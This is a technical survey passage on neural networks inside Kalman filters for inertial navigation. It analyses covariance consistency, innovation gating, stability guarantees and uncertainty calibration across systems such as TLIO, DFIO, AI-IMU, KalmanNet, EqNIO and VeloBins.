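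With an ordinary sensor, an engineer can sometimes calculate the correlation exactly. *SC-KF Mobile Robot Localization* does this for robots that infer their movement from successive laser or camera measurements. In its simplest example, a robot on a straight line repeatedly measures its distance to one landmark. A reading that is too long makes the movement before it look too short and the movement after it look too long. These two errors cancel, so the correct position variance stays constant, but a filter that ignores the correlation adds $2\sigma^2$ at every step, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one distance reading. Ignoring the correlation makes the filter too cautious here, but would make it overconfident if overlapping windows had positively correlated errors.

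This calculation requires a noise model for each reading and a formula for how that noise affects the displacement. An engineer could trace sensor noise through a neural network by differentiating the network. But when a network's estimate is wrong because its training data included no side-stepping, the error doesn't come from sensor noise, and the engineer has no comparable model for it.

Another option is to update once a second with windows that don't overlap. This would make the covariance easier to defend but the path less accurate, since Liu and colleagues found that frequent updates gave more accurate paths despite the correlation. They also found that giving the network more than one second of readings reduced its displacement errors but not the error of the whole path, because successive errors became more correlated. Chen and colleagues note that even separate windows aren't fully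 independent, because each starts with the velocity and orientation left by the one before.

Zou and colleagues make a much stronger independence assumption in MosaicIMU. Their network predicts a velocity for each of 500 readings in a 2.5-second window, and the filter uses the average. They neglect correlations between the 500 errors, so if each prediction has a variance of $s^2$, they assign the average a variance of $s^2/500$. If the network misjudges the person's speed by about the same amount throughout the window, the true variance is close to $s^2$, and the reported standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 22.

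A method called covariance intersection offers a real guarantee for unknown correlations. It combines two estimates with covariances $A$ and $B$ by the rule

$$P^{-1} = \omega A^{-1} + (1 - \omega) B^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

and the result never understates the uncertainty, provided that $A$ and $B$ don't either. *Data-Efficient Collaborative Decentralized Thermal-Inertial Odometry* (2022) uses it to combine data from several drones without tracking how their errors are related. Twenty estimates with a variance of $s^2$ would still have a variance of $s^2$ after combination. That is correct if their errors are identical and wasteful if they are independent. The guarantee also requires a trustworthy covariance for each network output, so it solves only part of the problem.

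A network can also learn the correlation from data. *Trust to Teach* does this for two IMUs that share one network. If both velocity estimates have variance $s^2$ and their correlation is 0.8, their average has a variance of $0.9s^2$, but a filter that assumed independence would compute $0.5s^2$. A learned correlation may be wrong on unfamiliar motion, however, and the one in *Trust to Teach* covers two outputs from the same moment, not successive outputs.

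### The innovation gate

TLIO has a defence against occasional bad outputs. Before each update, it compares the network's displacement with the filter's prediction and discards the output if

$$r^{\top}\big(H P H^{\top} + \hat\Sigma\big)^{-1} r > 11.345$$

The difference $r$ is called the innovation, and the test is an innovation gate. If the filter's assumptions held, only 1% of good outputs would exceed the threshold.

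The gate checks whether the network's output agrees with the filter's prediction, so it works best against a sudden error while the filter is still accurate. Suppose someone on a rolling chair moves 0.8 m in a second, the network reports 0.2 m, and the innovation along that axis has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the filter predicts 0.8 m, the score is (0.6/0.1)² = 36, and the gate discards the output. But if earlier wrong outputs have already pulled the filter's prediction down to 0.3 m, the score is 1, and the gate accepts the output even though both values are wrong. It would now discard a correct output of 0.8 m, which would score 25.

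The filter can reach this state even if the gate rejects the first few errors. Each time the gate discards an output, the filter relies on integration alone, so its covariance $P$ grows. Because $P$ is in the denominator of the test, the same wrong displacement gets a lower score the next time. If the network keeps making the error, the gate may eventually accept it, and the update then shrinks $P$ around a wrong velocity. The correction can also change the tilt and bias estimates, which then distort later integration.

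Inflating the covariance tenfold makes overconfidence less likely, but it also makes the gate more lenient, so bad network outputs are harder to catch. If the gate uses the inflated covariance, as the update does, an error along one axis must exceed 10.7 of the network's reported standard deviations before the gate discards the measurement, even if the filter's own prediction is perfect.

### Training the network through the filter

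Liu and colleagues trained TLIO's network without the filter. *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* (Gu and Zou, 2026) adds a second training stage that uses the filter's output. Its system, DFIO, first trains a network on half-second windows, much as TLIO does. It then runs the filter, measures the error in the corrected position, and calculates how a small change in the network's displacement or covariance would have changed that error. The second stage adjusts only the network's two output layers.

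Gu and Zou tested the systems on 15 recordings from the TLIO project. They calculate ATE as the mean distance from the true path, not the root-mean-square distance.

| System | Outputs trained through the filter | Mean ATE (m) | Median ATE (m) | Mean error over 1 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLIO | none | 1.957 | 1.610 | 0.140 |
| DFIO, first stage only | none | 1.840 | 1.856 | 0.102 |
| DFIO variant | covariance | 1.897 | 1.758 | 0.085 |
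| DFIO variant | displacement | 1.795 | 1.631 | 0.085 |
| DFIO | both | 1.699 | 1.645 | 0.084 |

DFIO reduced the mean ATE by 13.2% and the one-second error by 39.6% compared with TLIO. The improvement in one-second error is convincing because the error fell on all 15 recordings. The ATE rose on nine of the 15, and the 95% confidence interval for its mean change runs from a reduction of 0.92 m to an increase of 0.29 m. Nearly half of the reduction in mean ATE came from the new network before any training through the filter.

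DFIO also loses a guarantee that TLIO kept. Its update treats the position and heading at the start of each window as exactly known, so it has no clone of the earlier pose. Mourikis and colleagues had criticized this kind of shortcut because the converted measurement contains the filter's own earlier error, and engineers must therefore inflate the measurement's covariance to keep the filter consistent.

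The effect on DFIO's covariance follows from its equations. Along one axis, with a variance of $P^-$ before the update and a network variance of $N$, the variance afterwards is

$$P^+ = \frac{P^- N}{P^- + N} < N$$

The reported position variance is therefore always smaller than the network's variance for a single half-second movement, however long the person has been walking. In the corridor example, DFIO's rule would report 0.92 m² after the update, while the true variance would be about 10.8 m². The rule also treats each displacement as an absolute position fix, which can give the filter false information about heading.

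The second training stage does not expose this problem, because it resets the position, velocity and orientation to their true values at the start of every window. The starting point is therefore known in training, but in use errors carry over from one window to the next. The training loss penalizes NEES values far from 3, but Gu and Zou call this term a heuristic that does not guarantee calibrated uncertainty. Their six performance measures cover position and heading errors, and none tests the covariance.

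A different update rule could fix the missing clone, but training a network through a filter also changes what its covariance means. In *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Russell and Reale (2019) explain that the network should learn the true covariance of the measurement errors if the filter's assumptions hold; otherwise, the learned covariance can compensate for other weaknesses in the filter. Liu and colleagues gave a similar reason for training TLIO's network separately from the filter.

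*How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (2020) tested learned noise settings outside inertial navigation. In one experiment, an extended Kalman filter tracked a car from camera images. Its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the errors fit the filter's covariance better, was 304 with hand-tuned noise settings, 140 with separately trained ones and about 40 with settings trained through the filter. The tracking error hardly changed, so training through the filter can make its final covariance more realistic. But in a simulated task with constant noise, most of the filters scored slightly better after learning noise levels that varied, which described the simulation incorrectly.

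*Differentiable Factor Graph Optimization for Learning Smoothers* (2021) found a similar difference when tracking a disk that was sometimes hidden from the camera. A separately trained noise model gave the expected size of the measurement error. Models trained through the estimator gave a larger uncertainty when the disk was hidden, because the measurement was then useless. This is sensible for tracking, but this uncertainty no longer describes the measurement error alone.

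An inspector can check the covariance from TLIO's network by comparing it with displacement errors, as Liu and colleagues did. The same check is harder to interpret for DFIO, because a mismatch might be a network fault or a useful compensation for the filter. The inspector would therefore have to test the covariance of the whole system over complete paths, and repeat the test if an engineer changed the filter's noise settings or update rate.

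The length of the training sequences limits what this compensation can achieve. *A Self-Supervised, Differentiable Kalman Filter for Uncertainty-Aware Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2022) used longer sequences so that its network would learn to output a larger covariance for measurements that harm later estimates. DFIO adjusts its network after each half-second window and does not trace errors back to earlier windows. Its training therefore cannot directly penalize a small error that becomes serious only when it repeats for minutes, as may have happened when TLIO's wearer side-stepped. Gu and Zou list training over longer sequences as future work.

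## Which guarantees survive when a network only adjusts the filter or is bound by symmetry?

TLIO's network outputs a displacement, and no theorem bounds its error. Other designs restrict the network by giving it a smaller job, such as choosing how much the filter should trust a measurement, or by forcing its output to obey a known symmetry. Each restriction lets an engineer prove some guarantee without inspecting the network's weights.

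### A network that sets the measurement noise

A car on a road rarely slides sideways or leaves the ground, so a filter can use zero as an approximate measurement of the car's sideways and upward velocities. How strictly the filter should enforce this depends on the manoeuvre, since a car slips more in a bend than on a straight.

Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel (2019), in *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning*, trained a small network to make this judgement. It has 6,210 parameters and reads the last 15 IMU readings, or 0.15 seconds. Its two outputs, $z_{\text{lat}}$ and $z_{\text{up}}$, set the covariance of the two zero-velocity measurements:

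$$N = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_{\text{lat}}^2\, 10^{\,3\tanh z_{\text{lat}}} & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma_{\text{up}}^2\, 10^{\,3\tanh z_{\text{up}}} \end{pmatrix}$$

The starting values are $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$ = 1 m/s and $\sigma_{\text{up}}$ = 3 m/s. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the network can raise or lower each variance by a factor of at most 1,000. An invariant extended Kalman filter does the rest of the computation.

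Brossard and colleagues tested the system on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car with cameras, a laser scanner and a moderately precise IMU. For each test recording, they trained the network on the others. The average translation error, measured over stretches of 100 to 800 m, was 1.10% of the distance travelled. The error was 0.98% for a laser-based method, 1.17% for a stereo camera method and 171% for plain integration.

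The 1.10% figure leaves out three recordings in which a logging fault lost a few seconds of data. The errors on those were 2.76%, 2.85% and 7.40%. These three recordings make up half of the total distance, and a length-weighted average over all ten would be about 2.8%. The estimator did not cause the gaps, but a car in traffic can also lose data.

On a highway recording, plain integration had an error of 5.35%, the filter with fixed covariances 1.94% and the full system 1.11%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the filter and its two assumptions about cars, and the rest from the network.

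### Stable for any output, but not consistent

The limit on the network's output has a useful consequence that Brossard and colleagues do not discuss. If $\bar N$ is the original covariance and $N_i$ the one the network chooses at time $i$, then

$$10^{-3}\,\bar N \preceq N_i \preceq 10^{3}\,\bar N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 10^{-3}\,\bar N^{-1} \preceq N_i^{-1} \preceq 10^{3}\,\bar N^{-1}$$

The 1968 stability theorem for linear filters uses $N_i^{-1}$ only inside the observability sum, between $\Phi^{\top} H^{\top}$ and $H\Phi$. Multiplying by these matrices and summing the terms preserves the inequalities. So if the filter with fixed covariance satisfies the condition with constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the filter with the network satisfies it with $\beta_1/1000$ and $1000\,\beta_2$. The controllability condition does not contain $N$. Since the theorem only requires that some positive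 constants exist, a linear filter stays stable for every sequence of network outputs, including random ones.

Stability says little about accuracy, as the trolley on a rail shows. Each step adds 1 m² of variance, and the true variance of a position fix is 2 m². Suppose that a network sets the variance of the fixes and is wrong by the full factor of 1,000 in one direction or the other:

| Variance assigned to a fix (m²) | Gain after settling | Reported variance (m²) | True variance (m²) |
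|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.99 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 44 | 22 |

The filter never diverges, but in the first row it reports a standard deviation of 4 cm when the true value is 1.4 m, so its average NEES is about 1,000. In the last row, it is too conservative. Its error variance is 22 times the best achievable, and it takes about 31 steps to halve an initial error.

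AI-IMU's covariances were not meant to be realistic. Training minimized the filter's position error and ignored the values of $N$. In a highway bend, the network raised a variance about a hundredfold, which for the sideways measurement corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 m/s, as if the car might be sliding sideways at 36 km/h. Brossard and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and explain that the network has learned to switch the assumption off when it doesn't help. The filter calculates its position covariance from these settings, so that covariance is not a measured error bar.

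The stability argument also applies only partly to AI-IMU, because the filter is nonlinear and its measurements leave position and heading unobservable. The assumption that the car does not slide sideways makes forward speed observable mainly during turns, because sideways acceleration then equals speed times turning rate. On a long straight road, a speed error can grow whatever covariance the network outputs.

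Brossard and colleagues suggest a way to avoid having to certify a network, though they did not test it. An engineer could derive a rule from the network's behaviour, such as how much to inflate the covariance at a given turning rate, and program that rule into an ordinary filter. The car would then navigate without a network, and an inspector could check the rule directly.

### Learned process noise under water

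Diker and Klein (2026), in *Neural Aided Adaptive Innovation-Based Invariant Kalman Filter*, let a network set the Kalman filter's process noise $Q$ for an underwater vehicle that measures its velocity with Doppler sonar. The network uses one second of IMU readings to estimate six noise variances, one for each axis of the gyroscope and accelerometer. Its last layer keeps each variance above a small positive constant, but the design sets no explicit upper limit.

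The stability theorem's controllability condition requires both an upper and a lower bound on $Q$. Because sensors have a limited range, a fixed network of this kind has a largest output, but it could be enormous without an explicit cap, which would take one line of code.

The filter also blends the network's estimate with a second one:

$$0.6\; G\,Q_{\text{net}}\,G^{\top} + 0.4\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} K_j r_j r_j^{\top} K_j^{\top}$$

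Here $G$ maps sensor noise to the filter's error variables, $r_j$ is one of the last $M$ innovations and $K_j$ is the corresponding gain. Diker and Klein included the second term so that the filter would not depend entirely on the network, but this term has no upper bound either. A run of faulty sonar readings produces large innovations, which the formula attributes to process noise. The filter then raises $Q$ and gives the next sonar readings more weight.

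Diker and Klein say that combining the invariant filter with adapted noise preserves the filter's theoretical guarantees. But their filter estimates sensor biases, which already breaks the exact symmetry, and they do not prove that the filter is stable with the adapted noise.

The network was trained on 48 minutes of simulated motion, in which the vehicle keeps a fixed orientation for each minute, even when it follows a circle. On 80 minutes of recordings from sea trials, the combined filter had a smaller position error than the methods it was compared with. But the noise added to those recordings was white and constant in strength, at levels within the range used in the simulation. The test shows that the network can recognize a familiar kind of noise in real motion, but it is weaker evidence that the network can follow changes in a real sensor's noise.

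### Removing the bias before the filter

Altawaitan and colleagues keep biases out of a camera-aided invariant filter by using a network to predict them from the last second of IMU readings. To train the network without bias labels, they subtract the predicted bias, integrate the corrected readings from a known starting state and penalize the difference from the true motion.

Without noise, the filter's error equation is exactly linear, provided that the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong by $\delta b$, the equation becomes

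$$\dot\xi = A\,\xi + B(\hat\chi)\,\delta b$$

where $A$ is the constant matrix of the invariant filter and $B$ depends on the estimated orientation, velocity and position. The dependence on the estimate has come back through the network's error.

The filter's covariance also lacks a term for $\delta b$. It treats the corrected readings as if they contained only white noise. Suppose that the network leaves an accelerometer bias of $b$ uncorrected and that the noise density is $\sigma$. After $t$ seconds without camera measurements, the bias has caused a position error of $bt^2/2$, while the standard deviation due to accelerometer noise is $\sigma\sqrt{t^3/3}$. Along one axis, this gives

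$$\text{NEES} = \frac{3\,b^2\,t}{4\,\sigma^2}$$

Altawaitan and colleagues used $\sigma$ = 0.1 in SI units for their drone. With that value and a bias error of 0.1 m/s², the error after four seconds is 0.8 m and the reported standard deviation is 0.46 m. After a minute, the error is 180 m and the reported standard deviation is 27 m. The filter becomes steadily more overconfident, and it cannot correct the bias when the camera returns because it has no bias variable.

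Regular measurements limit the position error that a wrong bias causes. If the trolley's sensors overstate every step by 1 m and the gain is 0.5, the position error settles at 1 m instead of growing. A designer could therefore recover a weak guarantee by limiting the predicted bias to the manufacturer's specified range. This bounds the bias error, which in a linear filter with sufficient measurements also bounds the resulting position error.

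Altawaitan and colleagues tested their new filter on six drone flights. Its average position error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.23 m for a conventional filter that estimated the biases itself. The new filter also did better when they removed the camera measurements for one to four seconds. They changed both the filter and the source of the bias estimate, so it is unclear from these results how much the symmetry contributed.

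The network's "bias" output can easily lose its physical meaning. In a further experiment, on a known racing pattern without a camera, the researchers trained the network to match changes in position. The output then had to compensate for the unknown starting velocity, and they say that it no longer represented the sensor's true bias. Over 30 seconds, the position error was 0.77 m, compared with 0.42 m for IMO, which estimates displacement directly.

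### Keeping the bias where the filter can correct it

Guo, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LBDU-VIO*, make the opposite choice. They keep the biases in the filter and use a network $f$ to predict how they change:

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + f(b_k, u_k, \dot u_k)\,\Delta t$$

where $u$ is the IMU reading and $\dot u$ its rate of change. A second network sets the gyroscope and accelerometer noise at every reading. The filter gives up exact symmetry, but its covariance includes uncertainty about the bias, and camera measurements can correct a bad prediction.

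During a camera outage, the learned $f$ could amplify an error in the bias estimate, whereas a conventional filter holds that estimate constant between corrections. If errors grew by 10% per second, they would be 2.6 times as large after ten seconds. Training gives little protection against this, because the bias networks learned from stretches of only 16 readings, or 80 milliseconds. The noise network's outputs are exponentials, so they are always positive, but nothing explicitly limits how small or large they can get.

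The method still performed well in tests. Across five drone flights with a ten-second image outage, its average error per metre of path was 0.140 m, compared with 0.187 m for the best competing method. On one difficult flight, the position error stayed at 5 to 6 m after the images returned. Observability theory predicts this, because a camera without known landmarks cannot restore a lost absolute position.

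Guo and colleagues also tested the two learned parts separately and together, with a three-second outage. The average position error was 0.249 m with neither, 0.240 m with learned noise alone, 0.158 m with learned bias alone and 0.111 m with both. Changing the noise covariance hardly helped while the readings still contained an uncorrected bias.

LBDU-VIO and the system by Altawaitan and colleagues were both tested on EuRoC, a public set of drone recordings. On the two flights they have in common, LBDU-VIO's errors were 0.089 and 0.076 m, while the other system's were 0.148 and 0.130 m. This does not show which design is better, because LBDU-VIO's training data included flights in the same room as these tests, while the other network had trained only on flights in a machine hall.

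Their noise settings differ too. For EuRoC, Guo and colleagues list the manufacturer's accelerometer noise density as 0.002 in SI units, while Altawaitan and colleagues use 0.03, 15 times as large. Their gyroscope value is 59 times as large. Such large values leave some room in the covariance for bias errors, but they no longer describe the sensor's noise.

For a safety argument, keeping the bias in the filter seems better, because the exactly linear equation depends on a correct bias prediction, which is the hardest part to verify.

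### Learning the gain itself

KalmanNet, which Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues presented in 2022, gives the network more control over the filter. The filter still predicts the next state and measurement from the equations of motion. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, then computes the gain $K$ from the innovation and recent changes in the measurements and estimates, so the designer no longer has to specify $Q$ or $N$. In simulations and on data from a wheeled robot, KalmanNet was more accurate than conventional filters with inaccurate models.

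In its original form, the filter calculates no covariance, so it has no NEES to test and cannot run an innovation gate like TLIO's. It also loses the stability argument. The trolley's error is multiplied by $1 - K$ at each correction, so a constant gain of 2.5 would make the error grow by half every step, with alternating sign. The error cannot grow this way in a filter that calculates its gain from variances, because $P^-/(P^- + N)$ lies between 0 and 1 for any positive variances. A learned noise setting is therefore much safer than a learned gain. With many variables, limiting each entry of $K$ does not ensure stability, which depends on how successive corrections and predictions combine.

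Later work recovered a covariance. Klein, Revach and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can calculate it backwards from the gain if the measurements determine the whole state at once. When the sensor measures every variable directly, the formula is simply

$$P = K N$$

For the trolley's first correction, this gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 m², which is correct. But the formula assumes that the network outputs the optimal gain. If it outputs 0.5 instead, the formula gives 1 m², while the true variance is 2 m², so a worse gain can lower the calculated variance. Inertial navigation also rarely meets the condition on the measurements, because a position fix measures only three of a typical filter's fifteen variables.

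*Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada and colleagues, 2025) updates the covariance with Joseph's formula, as TLIO's filter does. The formula does not require an optimal gain, and for a gain of 0.5 it correctly gives 0.5² × 6 + 0.5² × 2 = 2 m². However, it requires correct values of $P^-$ and $N$, and a gain that does not depend on the current errors. A network that computes the gain from the innovation violates the last condition, because the innovation contains those errors. The recovered covariance is therefore a reasonable estimate that still needs testing.

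### Networks that turn with their input

If someone repeats a walk in a different direction, the estimated path should keep its shape and turn by the same angle. Engineers usually teach a network this rule by rotating the training data, but the network then follows it only approximately. *EqNIO* (Jayanth, Xu et al., 2024) instead builds the rule into the calculation.

The system uses the filter's orientation estimate to align the readings with gravity. A special network then computes a horizontal reference direction, expressed as a rotation $F$. The system rotates the readings $z$ into the axes defined by $F$, passes them to an ordinary network such as TLIO's, and rotates the resulting displacement $d'$ back, so that $\hat d = F d'$.

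The proof needs only one property. If the readings turn by an angle about the vertical, written as a rotation $R$, the reference must turn with them, so that $F(Rz) = R\,F(z)$. The ordinary network then receives

$$(RF)^{-1} R z = F^{-1} R^{-1} R z = F^{-1} z$$

which is the same input as before. It produces the same $d'$, and the system returns $RF d' = R\,\hat d$. The ordinary network's weights do not appear, so it can be as badly trained as you like. The special network has the required property because each of its linear layers only rescales horizontal vectors, turns them by 90 degrees and adds them up, and all of these operations give the same result before or after a rotation. The best version of EqNIO also handles mirror images.

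Jayanth and colleagues compared several networks with TLIO's filter. They trained the networks on the TLIO recordings and also tested them on Aria, a set of recordings from sensor-equipped glasses.

| Network | Exact symmetry | ATE on TLIO data (m) | ATE on Aria data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLIO, trained with rotated data | no | 1.81 | 1.29 |
| TLIO with an ordinary network choosing the reference | no | 1.43 | 1.21 |
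| EqNIO | yes | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| Network built entirely from symmetric layers | yes | 1.58 | 3.22 |

On the TLIO data, an ordinary network that chose the reference did just as well as EqNIO, so exact symmetry may not explain the improvement there. On the unfamiliar Aria data, EqNIO's error was 8% lower. The same kind of proof applies to the network in the last row, yet its error on Aria was almost three times EqNIO's.

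### Arbitrary rotations of the sensor

EqNIO's proof covers rotations about the vertical, so it depends on knowing which way is down. Its error grew when Jayanth and colleagues tilted the assumed direction of gravity by up to eight degrees. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GINIO*, extend the rule to any rotation $R$ of the sensor's axes:

$$\hat d(Rz) = R\,\hat d(z), \qquad \hat\Sigma(Rz) = R\,\hat\Sigma(z)\,R^{\top}$$

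The network's layers treat each reading as a vector and multiply all three of its components by the same learned number. The nonlinear steps use lengths, angles between vectors and cross products, which also preserve the rotational symmetry. For the covariance, the network predicts three variances that do not depend on orientation and a set of axes that rotates with the input.

Kim and colleagues tested complete systems, including their filters, on the original recordings and again after rotating the sensor axes at random. The table shows the ATE in metres.

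| Estimator | TLIO data | TLIO data, rotated | RIDI data | RIDI data, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with a filter | 1.73 | 35.70 | 1.21 | 2.99 |
| EqNIO | 1.55 | 76.39 | 2.41 | 3.46 |
| GINIO, world axes | 1.62 | 2.02 | 0.95 | 2.45 |
| GINIO, sensor axes | 2.70 | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

The test that produced the 76 m error tilted the readings away from the gravity-aligned axes that EqNIO's proof assumes, so the error does not contradict the proof. It does show that a proof gives little protection when its assumption fails. GINIO's error in world axes more than doubled on the RIDI data, even though its network satisfies the rule exactly. The proof covers only the network, but the complete estimator also contains a filter. When Kim and colleagues ran the network without a filter, its error stayed the same under rotation.

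They also physically remounted a cheap IMU inside a mobile robot, in two orientations absent from the training data. An ordinary network's error rose from 0.11 to 8.15 m, while GINIO's rose from 0.10 to 0.50 m. Rotating GINIO's recorded readings in software changed its error by less than a millimetre, so something other than the rotation itself must have caused the fivefold increase. Remounting can also change the biases, the vibration and the sensor's distance from the centre of rotation, which the proof excludes. The robot also drove different paths each time.

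A network that always outputs zero satisfies the symmetry rule perfectly, since zero turned by any angle is still zero. So does one that estimates 1.1 m/s for every person walking at 1.4 m/s. The rule only makes the error the same size in every orientation:

$$\lVert \hat d(Rz) - R\,d \rVert = \lVert \hat d(z) - d \rVert$$

The symmetry still helps verification, because a test with the sensor in one orientation counts as evidence for every orientation. An engineer can then spend the remaining test time on new gaits, people and surfaces, which the symmetry doesn't cover.

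### The designs compared

| Design | What the network controls | What remains provable | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-IMU, by Brossard and colleagues | Measurement noise, within a factor of 1,000 | A linear filter with such limits is stable for any output; its covariance may be wrong | 1.10% error on seven car recordings, about 2.8% on all ten |
| Underwater filter, by Diker and Klein | Part of the process noise | Noise stays positive; the stability argument also needs a ceiling | Smaller position error than competing methods in 80 minutes of sea trials with added noise |
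| Invariant filter, by Altawaitan and colleagues | Sensor bias | Exactly linear error equation without noise, if the bias is right | 0.19 m on six camera-aided flights, compared with 0.23 m |
| LBDU-VIO, by Guo and colleagues | Changes in bias, and sensor noise | No new theorem; the filter can still correct the bias | 25% less error per metre than the best competitor with a ten-second outage |
| KalmanNet | The gain | Neither stability nor a covariance; later versions recover a covariance under extra assumptions | More accurate than filters with inaccurate models |
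| EqNIO, by Jayanth and colleagues | Displacement and covariance | Both turn with the readings about the vertical | 1.43 m on TLIO data, compared with 1.81 m |
| GINIO, by Kim and colleagues | Displacement and covariance | Both turn with any rotation of the sensor axes, before the filter | 0.50 m after remounting, compared with 8.15 m |

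## Can a network's own statement of its uncertainty be trusted?

A symmetry proof can show that a network's covariance rotates correctly with the sensor, but not that the covariance is the right size. Its size comes from training, usually with a Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss.

### What the likelihood loss teaches

Suppose that for readings $z$ the network outputs a velocity $\hat v$ and a variance $s$ along one axis. A Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance gives the true velocity $v$ the probability density

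$$p(v \mid z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-\hat v)^2}{2s}\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the true velocities as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing $-\ln p$. Without its constant term, and with $e = v - \hat v$, this is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^2}{s} + \ln s\right)$$

TLIO's loss has the same form. For several axes at once, the expression becomes $e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e + \ln\det\Sigma$, up to a factor of one half.

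Now take all the training windows with the same readings $z$, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid z]$ be their mean squared error. Their average loss and its derivative are

$$\bar L(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{s} + \ln s\right), \qquad \frac{d\bar L}{ds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{m}{s^2}\right)$$

The derivative is zero at $s = m$, so the ideal network outputs its own mean squared error for those readings. The best $\hat v$ is again the average velocity $\mathbb{E}[v \mid z]$, which makes $m$ the variance of the velocity given the readings.

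This result holds even if the errors are not Gaussian, but a correct variance then no longer determines how often large errors occur. Gaussian errors exceed three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, while errors from other distributions with the same variance can do so up to 11% of the time.

The training loss penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. A variance ten times too small raises the average loss by 3.35, while one ten times too large raises it by only 0.70. However, the loss is computed only on the training data. If a network's typical error is 5 cm on its training recordings and 10 cm on new people, it will probably output an uncertainty of about 5 cm for both. The average squared error on new people is then four times the predicted variance.

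### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sensor noise and variation in the world, and a better model cannot reduce it (Daruna, Gong and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs*). Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, and more or better training data can reduce it.

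In inertial navigation, aleatoric uncertainty includes more than sensor noise, because the same second of readings can occur at different speeds. A longer window might distinguish those speeds, so this uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input.

The epistemic part arises because many sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well but disagree on unfamiliar motion. If $\theta$ stands for one such set of weights, the total variance is

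$$\operatorname{Var}(v \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[s_\theta(z)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\hat v_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term is the average variance that the networks output, and the second is the disagreement between their velocity estimates. TLIO and similar systems train one network and use its $s_\theta(z)$, so they leave out the second term. For a motion absent from the training data, the loss does not constrain $s_\theta(z)$, so it could be large or small.

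An ensemble, meaning several networks trained from different random starting points, estimates both terms. Suppose three networks each output a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If their velocity estimates for a walker are 1.38, 1.40 and 1.42 m/s, the combined standard deviation stays at about 0.1 m/s. If their estimates for someone on a rolling chair are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m/s, the combined standard deviation rises to 0.26 m/s.

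But the networks can agree on a wrong answer, as they probably would for someone standing still on a moving walkway. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially when they were all trained on the same recordings, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Tracing sensor noise through the network

An engineer who knows the sensor's noise can calculate its effect on a trained network's output. If $J$ describes how small changes in the readings change the output, then approximately

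$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,J^{\top}$$

Daruna and colleagues refine this calculation by treating the network's inputs and output as variables in a least-squares problem. To judge the result, they ran the network many times with random noise added to its inputs and measured the spread of its outputs. They tested the method on two sets of images and on recordings from a ground robot. Its estimates came closer to the measured spread than those of the methods they compared it with, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

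The measured spread depends only on how strongly the network responds to noise, so the test does not check whether the output is correct. A network that always outputs zero has $J = 0$, and the calculation would give it zero uncertainty. The method is useful for one known cause of error, but its result does not bound the total error.

### Velocity bins on 63 drone flights

The best way to check a reported covariance is to compare it with real errors. TLIO's reported uncertainty was close to correct on recordings similar to its training data. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

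*VeloBins* replaces the likelihood loss. For each axis, its network divides the range of possible velocities into 512 bins and assigns each bin a probability. The mean of this distribution is the velocity estimate, and its variance is the reported uncertainty. In training, the target is a Gaussian centred on the true velocity, with a standard deviation equal to the network's current error. A second loss term penalizes errors in the mean.

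The test set contained 63 flights from four drone datasets. The baseline was a standard regression network with the same input stage, filter and training data. After each update, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) of the filter's three velocity components should, 95% of the time, fall between about 0.22 and 9.35, so a score can be too low as well as too high.

| Training method | Updates within the 95% bounds | Direction of the mismatch |
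|---|---|---|
| Bins with error-sized targets (VeloBins) | 73% | somewhat overconfident |
| Bins trained by maximum likelihood | 64% | overconfident |
| Standard regression with the likelihood loss | 61% | overconfident |
| Bins trained only on velocity error | 49% | too cautious |

The median NEES for VeloBins was 3.08, against an ideal of 2.37, so the typical squared error was about 30% too large for the reported covariance. If every covariance were too small by this factor, only about 8% of updates would fall outside the bounds, but 27% did. The mismatch must therefore vary between updates, and multiplying all the covariances by one number would not remove it.

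These scores describe the filter's covariance after it has combined the network's output with the IMU data. The filter updates 20 times a second from overlapping one-second windows, without TLIO's tenfold covariance inflation, so correlated errors may account for some of the overconfidence. The network's own output also had a better negative log-likelihood than the baseline's on all four datasets. That measure improves with more accurate velocities as well as more realistic variances, so it does not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

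Part of the improvement may come from a safety margin in the training target. For windows with the same readings, the ideal output is the average of their target distributions. This average is spread out both because each target is as wide as the network's error and because the true velocities at the targets' centres differ. If $\hat v$ is the average velocity, each source of spread contributes the actual error variance $m$, so the ideal output variance is $2m$. A useful comparison would be a regression network with its predicted variance manually doubled.

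The last row of the table shows how much poor uncertainty estimates can affect navigation. On the racing dataset, the network trained only on velocity error predicted velocity more accurately than the regression network (an error of 0.173 m/s versus 0.206 m/s). But it reported such a large variance that the filter made little use of its output. Its ATE was 5.2 m, compared with 0.8 m for regression and 0.4 m for VeloBins.

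### Overconfidence on unseen recordings

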